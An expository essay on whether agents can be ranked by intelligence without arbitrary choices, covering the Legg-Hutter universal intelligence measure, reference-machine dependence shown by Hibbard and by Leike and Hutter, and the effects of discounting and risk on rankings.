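# Whether Agents Can Be Ranked by Intelligence Without Arbitrary Choices

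## What a comparison of intelligence requires

Ranking agents by intelligence means saying, for any two of them, which is more intelligent or that they are equal. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a person, a rat in a maze or a chess program. Psychologists have ranked people by test scores since Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905. Researchers in artificial intelligence want a ranking that also includes machines, whose senses, speed and surroundings may be nothing like a person's. Most formal work on such rankings starts from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one measure for all kinds of agents.

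Agents do well in some situations and badly in others, so ranking them overall requires combining many results, and different ways of combining them can produce different rankings. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Anyone who calls Kasparov more intelligent has decided that coping with new rules counts for more than strength under the old ones. That may well be a good decision, but a ranking of all possible agents needs a great many decisions like it.

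### An example with two environments

Suppose there are only two situations to consider, and call each an environment. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Agent B earns 0.5 and 0.6. The obvious way to get an overall score is a weighted average: give the first environment a weight w between 0 and 1, and the second the remainder, 1 − w. Then

- A scores 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w;
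- B scores 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.1w.

A ranks higher exactly when 0.7w > 0.3, or w > 3/7 (about 0.43). A wins by 0.60 to 0.55 with equal weights, but B wins by about 0.57 to 0.50 when the first environment has a weight of one third. The four results are the same in both cases and do not determine w.

Some pairs of agents rank the same way whatever the weights. An agent C that earns 0.4 and 0.2, for example, does worse than both A and B in each environment, so it comes last. Someone unwilling to choose w could therefore rank agents only where every w gives the same order. This puts A and B above C and leaves A and B unranked against each other. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial ordering; a complete ordering ranks every pair, though it may rank some as equal. Being unranked is different from being equal. If A and B were equal, any improvement to A would put it ahead. But an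 improved A that earns 0.91 and 0.31 still does worse than B in the second environment, so the two remain unranked.

Other concepts raise the same problem. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) study words whose application depends on several underlying dimensions, and ask how the comparative form of such a word depends on them. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel ask how, if at all, one can aggregate the dimensions into an overall verdict, and list welfare, democracy and biodiversity among the concepts that raise this question.

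Scoring one agent is different from comparing two. The weighted average gives A a number without reference to B, and the comparison follows from the numbers. A comparator instead compares the agents directly. It is a rule that takes two agents and returns "the first", "the second" or "equal". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) takes this approach and notes that a comparator may not be transitive. Numerical scores always are: if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. Suppose there are three environments, and the agent who wins more of them counts as more intelligent. If the order of finish is A, B, C in the first environment, C, A, B in the second and B, C, A in the third, then A beats B two to one, B beats C two to one, and C beats A two to one, so the rule gives no ranking. On the other hand, a comparator involves a weaker claim than a score, since it need not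 give any meaning to the size of a gap such as 0.60 against 0.55.

### Agents, environments and values

The numbers in the example were made up. In the formal theory, they come from a model that Legg and Hutter take from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards. The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The history is the record of all observations, rewards and actions so far. An agent, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history. An environment, written μ, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward given the history. Neither definition restricts how the agent or environment works internally, so an agent could be an algorithm or a person pressing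 buttons on a keyboard.

A tester cannot explain the goal of a test to a rat or an arbitrary machine, but can convey it by rewarding the desired behaviour, as animal trainers do. In this model, the reward comes from the environment, so the goal is part of the environment, and specifying an environment is enough to specify a test.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the model with a game. In each round, the player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1.

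An agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect there. To keep this total finite, Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game fits if a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, halving each round. "Always guess 1" then has value 0.5 and "always guess 2" has value 0.25. With coins that each land heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time and one head 18 per cent, so the values become 0.18 and 0.81. Like A and B, each player is ahead in one environment. A player who keeps count of the heads and adjusts does fairly well in both, and most people mean this adaptability when they speak of intelligence.

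A measure of intelligence has to range over many environments. Ranking agents by their value in a single, very clever environment would avoid the problem of weights, but Alexander proves that this fails for environments and agents without randomness. If any agent plays in such an environment and its actions are recorded, a second agent that ignores everything and repeats those actions will earn exactly the same total. Measured in that environment alone, the two agents are therefore equally intelligent.

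Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, which they think is as many as they reasonably can. These environments can still involve chance, since a program can calculate the probabilities of a coin toss without being able to predict the toss. The definition excludes environments that have no finite description, but nobody could test an agent in those by computer anyway. The remaining list is infinite, so some environments must count for more than others. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would give every agent a score of zero.

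### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, so they need a measure of simplicity. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print it. A typical string of random digits has a complexity roughly equal to its own length, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

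A program is always a program for some machine. The theory uses Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, and in particular universal Turing machines, each of which can imitate any other Turing machine when it receives a suitable description of it. The universal machine that one picks for measuring program length is the reference machine, written U. In effect it is the programming language. With p for a program and ℓ(p) for its length in bits, the complexity of a string x is

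$$K_U(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

There are many universal machines, and a string may have a short program on one and a long program on another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. Suppose someone replaces U with another universal machine U′. Because U′ is universal, there is a program q that makes it imitate U. Put q in front of the shortest program for x on U, and the two together make U′ produce x. So the complexity of x on U′ is at most its complexity on U plus the length of q. The same argument runs in the other direction with a different translating program. Together the two halves give the form of the theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025): for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

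$$K_U(x) - c \;\le\; K_{U'}(x) \;\le\; K_U(x) + c.$$

The constant c does not depend on x. If c is 1,000 bits, the choice of machine hardly matters for strings with complexities in the billions of bits. It may matter a great deal for a string with a 20-bit program, since the other machine may need as many as 1,020 bits. The theorem also allows the shift to differ between strings, so one string may become 1,000 bits more complex and another 1,000 bits less. The value of c depends on the pair of machines and can be arbitrarily large if one of them is sufficiently odd, which is why Legg and Hutter say only that the constant will be small for "reasonable" machines. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), an earlier and shorter statement of their measure, mentions the theorem and then fixes one universal machine.

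The complexity of a computable environment is the complexity of its number, written in binary, in an ordered list of all computable environments. A complex environment can still be easy. It may contain many intricate relationships but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if the agent does nothing.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter begin from words. They go through ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and find an individual who interacts with surroundings, who succeeds or fails by some standard, and who must cope with what it could not wholly anticipate. Their own summary is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula turns this sentence into a sum:

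$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here ϒ (upsilon) is the score of agent π. The set E, all computable environments with total reward of at most 1, represents the "wide range". The value V is how well the agent achieves the goal in environment μ. Each environment's weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), where K(μ) is its complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of complexity 10 has weight 1/1,024, and one of complexity 30 has about a millionth of that. The theory encodes programs so that no program is the beginning of another, which means the weights add up to at most 1 and every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

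If the two environments in the example were the only ones, their weights would determine whether A or B ranks higher. A ranks higher when the first environment's weight is more than three quarters of the second's. Since weights change by factors of two, A ranks higher if the first environment's shortest program is no longer than the second's, and B ranks higher if it is even one bit longer. The invariance theorem allows a change of reference machine to shift program lengths by far more than one bit, so such a change can reverse a ranking.

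Legg and Hutter justify favouring simplicity by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A candidate asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. A good measure should, on average, reward agents that reason this way, and it will if it gives simple environments more weight.

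Even for those who accept Occam's razor, it does not determine the weights, because it requires only that simpler environments count for more. Weights of 4 to the power −K would also satisfy it and would fall off much faster. In support of the factor of one half, Legg and Hutter point out that each bit has two possible states and that this particular distribution supports strong theorems about learning. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula, so one can evidently accept the informal definition without accepting the weights.

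The scores are sensible in simple cases. An agent that acts at random does badly. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations does better, and one whose table covers the last two steps does better still. Deep Blue scores below even the simple table-keeper because it excels in one fairly complex environment, chess, but fails in the many simple ones where a little learning helps. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its history and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate the scores, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable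 for evaluating real agents directly.

The Legg-Hutter score remains in use as an ideal. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it inspires a continuum of intelligence that runs through human-level and superhuman systems up to AIXI. Other work keeps the weighted sum but allows different weights. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite set of environments with a finite list of tasks, each with its own non-negative weight. The example of A and B is a case with two tasks. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a class of "weighted intelligence measures", one for each assignment of non-negative weights to environments, with the Legg-Hutter measure as the prototype.

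Legg and Hutter write that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria" and "is in no way anthropocentric". Their argument for this supports their choice of E better than their choice of weights. They start from the defects of human tests, which combine scores on logical, verbal and visual problems in proportions that reflect the culture and theories of the people who set them. By contrast, every general model of computation proposed so far has the same power, so computation seems independent of culture and species, and weights based on it should be too. This reasoning supports the choice of E because whether an environment is computable does not depend on the machine. It gives less support to the weights because universal machines can all compute the same things but differ in which of those things have short programs. Legg and Hutter concede in the same discussion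 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but they do not prove this.

### Three senses of "non-arbitrary"

Whether this concession matters depends on what counts as an arbitrary choice. On the strictest reading, a ranking is non-arbitrary only if it holds under every admissible choice. If any weight from 0 to 1 is admissible, A ranks above C under all of them but above B under only some. If only weights between 0.45 and 0.8 were admissible, A would also rank above B under all of them, but someone would have to justify the lower limit of 0.45.

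On another reading, a choice is not arbitrary if the meaning of "more intelligent" requires it, so that anyone who chose differently would be talking about something else. The meaning surely rules out some definitions. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) imagines defining intelligence as the time an agent takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence. It is much less likely that the meaning requires a weight above 3/7. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that there is strictly no right or wrong way to replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, only more and less satisfactory ways. Carnap also thought that the word "probability" had covered two distinct concepts, with no broader concept to unite them, and something similar could be true of "intelligence". Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child,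 who learns fast but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult, and they trace the disagreement to how much time one allows for learning. The concept may even require a parameter. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), relativity to a domain such as arithmetic, language or chess "is not a defect of the measure", because intelligence is always intelligence with respect to some domain.

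There is also a weaker reading, on which a choice is not arbitrary if good reasons support it, even if they do not compel it. Occam's razor is meant as such a reason. Carnap's criteria for a satisfactory definition provide others: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. But such reasons can favour more than one candidate. Chen applies Carnap's criteria to six existing definitions, including the maximisation of reward, and recommends a different one, which combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions.

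The same ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another. If an employer's work involves the example's two environments equally often, equal weights are reasonable, and they put A above B. An employer whose work involves the first environment a third of the time has an equally good reason to put B above A, and neither employer has misunderstood the word "intelligent".

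## How the choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking

The invariance theorem limits how much a change of reference machine can alter the length of an environment's shortest program, and therefore the environment's weight. If no environment's complexity changes by more than c bits, no weight grows or shrinks by more than a factor of 2<sup>c</sup>. Legg and Hutter write that this "affords us some protection", but the protection is very weak. A ranking depends on the weights relative to one another. If one environment's shortest program gets c bits longer and another's gets c bits shorter, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of 4<sup>c</sup>, which is about a million when c = 10.

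### One bit is enough

In the earlier example, agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second, and agent B earns 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the shortest program for each environment is 10 bits long on some machine U. Each environment then has weight 1/1,024, so A scores 1.2/1,024 and B scores 1.1/1,024.

Another machine, U′, is a modified version of U. Given a program that starts with 0, U′ removes the 0 and runs the rest as U would. Given a 1 followed by nine 0s, it runs the second environment. It does nothing with any other program. U′ is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit added at the front. The second environment still has a 10-bit program on U′, but the first now needs 11 bits, so its weight halves. A's score falls to 0.75/1,024 and B's to 0.85/1,024, which puts B ahead even though no environment's complexity has changed by more than one bit.

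A would have stayed ahead after the change of machine if its lead had been large enough. A's total is the sum of its margins over B in the environments where A does better, with each margin multiplied by the environment's weight. B's total is defined the same way, and the agent with the larger total ranks higher. On U, the totals are 0.4/1,024 for A and 0.3/1,024 for B. A change of machine can divide A's total by as much as 2<sup>c</sup> and multiply B's by as much as 2<sup>c</sup>, so the invariance theorem guarantees that A stays ahead only if A's total is more than 4<sup>c</sup> times B's. The required lead is fourfold for a shift of one bit and about a millionfold for a shift of ten bits.

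Predictions depend much less on the choice of machine. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which Hutter built AIXI, considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives shorter programs more weight. On a computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the reference machine can therefore add only a fixed number of errors, which matter less as the sequence gets longer. This lets theorists do without a preferred machine. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the theorems people prove in this field always hold for every universal machine. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces an arbitrary choice of prior beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine, and then proves its result for all machines. However, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026)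 shows that although a performance guarantee for a trained predictor keeps its form when the machine changes, its constants may be large, since they grow exponentially with the length of the program that translates between the machines.

The constant's effect on an intelligence score does not fade as the agent gains experience, because the score is a single sum with fixed weights. The sum depends mostly on environments with short programs, where a few dozen bits make a great difference. Alexander points out that an agent's performance in environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determines its score, even though almost all environments are more complex.

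### A machine for any chosen environment

U′ tips a close contest. A machine can also make one environment outweigh all the others put together, as Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved. His Proposition 1 starts with any computable environment μ and any positive number ε, however small. There is then a universal machine on which every agent π satisfies

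$$\tfrac{1}{2}V_\mu^\pi \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}V_\mu^\pi + \varepsilon.$$

In words, every agent's score lies within ε of half its value in μ.

To construct the machine, Hibbard takes an ordinary universal machine U₀ and a whole number n large enough for 2<sup>−n</sup> to be smaller than ε. The new machine handles programs like this:

- the one-bit program "1" runs μ;
- a program that starts with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, never halts;
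- a program that starts with n + 1 zeros does whatever the rest of it would do on U₀.

The machine is universal, since it can run everything that U₀ can. The environment μ now has complexity 1 and therefore weight 1/2. Every other environment's program has n + 1 extra zeros in front, which divides the environment's old weight by 2<sup>n+1</sup>. The old weights summed to at most 1, so the new weights of these other environments sum to less than ε. They therefore add less than ε to any agent's score.

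It follows that μ alone fixes the order of two agents whenever their values in μ differ by at least 2ε. If π earns at least 2ε more than ρ there, then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}V_\mu^\pi \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}V_\mu^\rho + \varepsilon \;>\; \Upsilon(\rho).$$

Since ε can be as small as one likes, any difference at all in μ is enough for some machine.

In the coin game with fair coins, "always guess 1" has value 0.5 and "always guess 2" has value 0.25. The difference is 0.25, so ε can be 0.125 and n can be 4. On the resulting machine, "always guess 1" scores at least 0.25 and "always guess 2" scores less than 0.25. If the coins instead land heads nine times in ten, the values are 0.18 and 0.81. On a machine built around that game, "always guess 2" scores at least 0.405 and "always guess 1" scores less than 0.215. The ranking reverses even though both measures cover the same environments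 and give more weight to those with shorter programs.

The construction also favours the kind of agent that Legg and Hutter wanted to rank low. The measure formally covers a wide range of environments, but in practice it tests one skill. If μ is chess, Deep Blue ranks above the simple table-keeping programs. If μ is the game with fair coins and ε is small enough, an agent that always guesses 1 ranks above one that counts heads and adjusts, provided the latter ever guesses anything else.

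Hibbard concluded only that the measure needed some constraint on the choice of machine to avoid favouring specific environments.

### AIXI on another machine

The reference machine sets the weights that the measure uses to add up results, and AIXI uses the same weights as its prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible environments before it has observed anything. AIXI's top score assumes that both use the same machine, but AIXI can be built with one machine and measured with another. Hibbard noticed that a finite table of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps is enough to define an environment that gives AIXI no reward during those steps and gives some other agent full reward. If most of the reward that counts falls within those steps, the other agent can outscore AIXI on a machine built around this environment.

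Hutter, who had defined AIXI, carried this furthest with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper uses the measure defined above, except that it discounts later rewards instead of capping the total and admits a slightly larger class of environments. Most of its proofs depend on a short lemma. If we shrink all the weights from any universal machine by the same factor and add the freed weight to any single environment, we get another legitimate set of universal weights, since every environment still has a positive weight and the total is still at most 1.

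Their Corollary 14 shows that adding one environment can be enough to reverse a ranking. Let a be the first action that AIXI takes. In the added environment, a leads to "hell", meaning reward 0 forever, and every other first action leads to "heaven", meaning reward 1 forever. If this environment gets weight 1 − ε and all the old weights are multiplied by ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, an agent that takes a different first action and then stays idle scores at least 0.999, while AIXI scores at most 0.001.

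### The dogmatic prior

Corollary 14 keeps AIXI fixed and changes the measure, but Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior changes AIXI and can make it copy any computable agent, even a foolish one.

Call the agent to be copied π, and let ξ stand for the mixture of all environments under some ordinary set of weights. The construction needs one special environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π would have done, ν produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ does. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. Because π is computable, ν belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers. The new prior is

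$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

An AIXI with this prior still learns from experience, but experience cannot correct the prior while AIXI behaves like π, because ν and ξ then produce the same observations with the same probabilities. The odds remain 1 to ε in favour of ν, so AIXI gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a probability of ε/(1 + ε).

At every step, AIXI can keep acting like π or depart from it. If it keeps acting like π, its expected reward is the same as π's in ξ, because ν and ξ agree about that. If it departs, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore does what π would do for as long as π's expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above ε. With ε = 0.01, it will stick to a course with an expected reward of 2 per cent of the maximum even if, under ordinary weights,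 a single different action would almost certainly lead to perfect reward.

In an example from Leike and Hutter, a task gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit, and the policy π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding prior also gets a third of the bits right, so an agent that guesses at random does better. If the task is to choose repeatedly among several slot machines, the prior can keep AIXI at any machine that gives some reward. This kind of prior does not work on an agent that values only the next reward, because that agent has no later rewards to lose.

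They attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries, so a bias in the prior can last indefinitely. An agent that explores more can overcome this bias. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, makes exploratory moves that AIXI would not, and over time its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero whatever the reference machine. Exploration does not fix the intelligence measure, though, because in the environment of Corollary 14 the first action determines the outcome before an agent can explore.

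### From the bottom of the ranking to the top

Two further corollaries apply the dogmatic prior to rankings. Because of discounting, rewards after some step k hardly count, so AIXI earns nearly as much as π if it copies π for the first k steps. A small enough ε ensures that AIXI copies π for those k steps in every environment.

On an ordinary machine, the agent with the lowest score is AIXI's opposite, which minimises expected reward. No program can compute this agent in full, but a program can get as close to its score as we like by storing enough of its first actions in a table. If we take this program as π in Corollary 13, an AIXI that is dogmatic about it will also score close to the minimum. So two versions of AIXI that differ only in their reference machine can come first and almost last in the same ranking.

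Corollary 15 uses the dogmatic weights for the measure instead. On such a machine the best agent copies π for all the steps that matter, so π itself scores within ε of the maximum. This works for every computable π, including one that does nothing. The maximum on that machine may be low, so an agent that does nothing may still score very low, but no other agent can score noticeably higher.

The indifference prior, another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, removes the ranking altogether. Suppose that only the first m steps count and that each action is either 0 or 1. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, it flips the agent's action in the corresponding step, and it then runs the rest of the program as an ordinary machine would. If m is 1, every ordinary program appears twice with the same weight, once with the agent's action as it is and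 once with the action flipped. Choosing 0 and choosing 1 then lead to exactly the same mixture of outcomes. The same holds for longer keys, so no action makes any difference to expected reward and all agents tie. (Here the weight of an outcome comes from all the programs that produce it, not just the shortest.)

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence", dependent on the choice of machine, and that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". "Relative" describes the result better than "subjective", because once the machine is fixed, every agent's score is a mathematical fact. But the score depends on both the agent and the machine, so the claim that A is more intelligent than B is incomplete unless the machine is specified.

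*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that this sensitivity to the reference machine could be a feature, because there are many kinds of intelligence. For instance, one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. Hibbard's construction is an extreme example of choosing a machine to favor particular environments.

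### How far the bad machines are from ordinary ones

One might hope to exclude such machines by requiring that the reference machine be easy to translate to and from some ordinary machine U. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the number of extra bits that the translations need:

| Prior | To run the bad machine on U | To run U on the bad machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
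| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U simulate itself, and the other K terms are the complexities of m, π and ε.

The requirement would be effective against the indifference prior. For an agent with a lifetime of a million steps, the limit for running U on the bad machine is a million bits, because every program has to begin with a key of that length. The requirement would be much less effective against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 1/1,000, running U on the bad machine takes at most 10 extra bits. In the other direction, the translator must include descriptions of π and ε, which are both short if π does nothing and ε is a round number. Corollaries 13 and 15 may require a much smaller ε, since it must be below π's expected future reward after every possible history of up to k steps. But the number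 of extra bits grows slowly as ε shrinks, and an ε of one in a million still takes only 20. Hibbard's machine for the coin game is even closer to an ordinary one, since it runs all of U₀'s programs with the addition of five zeros.

Leike and Hutter object more generally that anyone who requires short translations to and from U must first choose U, so the requirement only replaces one arbitrary choice with another.

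### Are the machines too contrived to matter?

Nobody would choose any of these machines for an intelligence test except to show that the choice of machine can change the ranking. The dogmatic machine has a description of the favoured agent built into it, and Hibbard's machine assigns its shortest program to one environment. The indifference machine fits one particular lifetime, and the theorem fails if the agent lives longer and the machine isn't changed. Leike and Hutter write that the machines behind both priors should be considered "unnatural", and they offer their results as a guide in the search for a natural one. That search has not succeeded so far.

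Legg and Hutter had already proposed limiting the complexity of the reference machine, measured for instance by the number of states and symbols it uses. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions picking the machine with the fewest states as one such criterion. Legg and Hutter expect simple machines to agree closely about highly intelligent agents, and they report that the order of the simple agents they discuss was "not particularly sensitive to natural choices" of machine.

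This expectation has some merit. Switching between ordinary reference machines lengthens some programs and shortens others, and the score adds up results from a great many environments. An agent that is ahead in nearly all of them is unlikely to lose its lead. Even if each agent is ahead in some environments, the comparison might change little if the changes in program length are unrelated to the agents' strengths, since their effects would then tend to cancel.

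But Legg and Hutter's simple agents are a poor test of it. The program that keeps a table of rewards beats the random agent in almost every environment, and the program with a longer table can exploit any regularity that the shorter one can. Almost any weights would put these agents in the same order. A better test would compare agents with different strengths, such as A and B.

Ordinary machines also differ in systematic ways. When Hibbard proposed writing environments in a normal programming language, he noted that building in numerical operations would shift the weights towards environments that resemble the physical world, which people describe largely in numbers. He regarded this as an advantage. But an agent good at numerical patterns would presumably gain from such a language, and an agent with other strengths would lose. Neither a language with built-in arithmetic nor one without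 it is a contrived choice.

The theorems therefore still prove, despite the objection, that no invariance theorem for rankings can cover all universal machines. Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. So if two agents' values differ in some computable environment, each agent does better than the other in at least one, and Hibbard's construction provides a machine for each order.

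These are all statements that a suitable machine exists. They do not show how often two ordinary machines disagree, or whether they disagree about agents that anyone wants to compare. Nobody can check this directly, because no program can calculate the scores. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes that a better-behaved class of machines must not allow arbitrary weights, since these lead back to the full range of priors. *From AGI to ASI* reports that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but warns that in practice it may have an impact "beyond a theoretical nuisance".

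## Time, risk, reward scales and the limits of the agent

Even if everyone agreed on one reference machine, so that every environment had a fixed weight, two people could still rank the same agents differently. The weight multiplies an agent's value in the environment, a single number that stands for a long and possibly random series of rewards. Someone has to decide how much early rewards count relative to late ones, whether a gamble is as good as its average reward, and what a unit of reward in one environment is worth in another. They also have to decide where the agent stops and its surroundings begin.

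### Early and late rewards

A slow learner earns nothing for ten steps and then 1 at every step. A steady agent always earns 0.5. If they play for ever, both totals are infinite and give no ranking. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Geometric discounting shrinks the weight by the same factor γ, between 0 and 1, at each step. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, an agent's value is

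$$V = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1} r_t,$$

where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t. The steady agent scores 0.5 whatever γ is. The slow learner scores γ<sup>10</sup>, the share of the weight that falls after step ten. That is 0.35 if γ is 0.9 and 0.60 if γ is 0.95, and the order flips at about 0.933, where γ<sup>10</sup> is one half.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives the effective horizon of geometric discounting as ln(1/2)/ln γ, the number of steps that carry half the weight. At the flipping point this is ten steps, exactly as long as the slow learner takes to learn. A stricter definition in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) counts the steps that carry all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If γ is 0.95 and the fraction is 1 per cent, that horizon is 90 steps.

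Any list of non-negative weights with a finite sum can serve as a discount function. The slow learner leads whenever more than half of the weight falls after step ten:

| Weights on the steps | Slow learner | Steady agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Equal, over a lifetime of 15 steps | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Equal, over a lifetime of 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.5 |
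| Power, 1/t<sup>2</sup> | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Power, 1/t<sup>1.1</sup> | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average over an endless run | 1 | 0.5 |

With power discounting, nobody needs to fix a horizon, because the horizon grows as the agent ages. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends it partly for this reason. With weights of 1/t<sup>2</sup>, ten steps of learning without reward are not worthwhile at step 1, but they are from step 11 onwards, when more than half of the remaining weight lies beyond them. The exponent is still a free parameter, and the table shows that it can determine which agent ranks higher.

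Power discounting is also time consistent, meaning that the relative weight of two given steps never changes. Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward by its distance from the present, lacks this property. Suppose the weight is 1/(1 + delay)<sup>2</sup>, one agent earns 0.5 at step 6, and another earns 1 at step 7. Viewed from step 1, the second agent leads by 0.020 to 0.014. Viewed from step 6, the first leads by 0.5 to 0.25. The ranking therefore also depends on when the agents are compared.

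In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter called the horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in his model, some years before he and Leike published their results on reference machines. One of his candidates for a universal choice multiplies the reward at step k by 2<sup>−K(k)</sup>, where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. But this discount depends on the reference machine, so it replaces the choice of a horizon with the choice of a machine. Hutter also considered the average reward over an endless run and found that no finite number of early steps affects it, so an agent that wastes its first million steps gets the same average as one that learns in ten.

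The concept of intelligence seems to rule out that result because, as Hibbard says, speed of learning is part of intelligence. He also points out that an agent generally needs time to learn a new environment, which counts against putting almost all the weight on the first few steps. Between these extremes, the concept gives little guidance. For example, it gives no reason to prefer a horizon of twenty steps to one of five.

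Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without a free parameter, and they objected to geometric discounting because, for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. They therefore dropped discounting and relied on their cap of 1 on total reward. But the weights on tasks then determine how much early and late rewards count. For example, two versions of one task might give rewards of 2<sup>−t</sup> and 0.01 × 0.99<sup>t−1</sup> for full marks at step t. The steady agent scores 0.5 in both, while the slow learner scores 0.001 in the first and 0.90 in the second. Both versions satisfy the cap, so both are included in the sum, and their program lengths determine which gets more weight.

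Hibbard describes two problems with combining weights over time with weights over environments. A few lucky actions early in a simple environment may count for more than good play in a very hard one. Complex environments also take longer to learn, so if every environment uses the same time schedule, even the best agents earn almost no reward in the most complex ones. He suggests different schedules for different environments, and his own finite measure allows a longer time limit in environments with more internal states. This is sensible, but it requires a series of choices where geometric discounting required one. Alexander regards discounting as full of arbitrary decisions, none of which has any known intrinsic relation to intelligence. His criticism is perhaps too strong, since learning speed matters, but it is fair about the exact numbers.

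### The agent that stops early

Alexander also describes an agent that copies another agent, A, until its total reward reaches a chosen level, and then skips every later turn. Skipping a turn gives zero reward. If rewards are never negative, A's total cannot fall, so A finishes with at least as much as the agent that stops. But if rewards can be negative, A may lose what it has already earned.

Let the level be 1, and take two environments in which A soon earns 1. Playing on earns another 3 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second. The agent that stops ends with 1 in both, while A ends with 4 and −1. A has the better mean, 1.5 against 1, but the worse minimum, −1 against 1. If a combined score gives the minimum weight λ and the mean weight 1 − λ, A scores 1.5 − 2.5λ and the agent that stops scores 1, so A leads only if λ is below 0.2.

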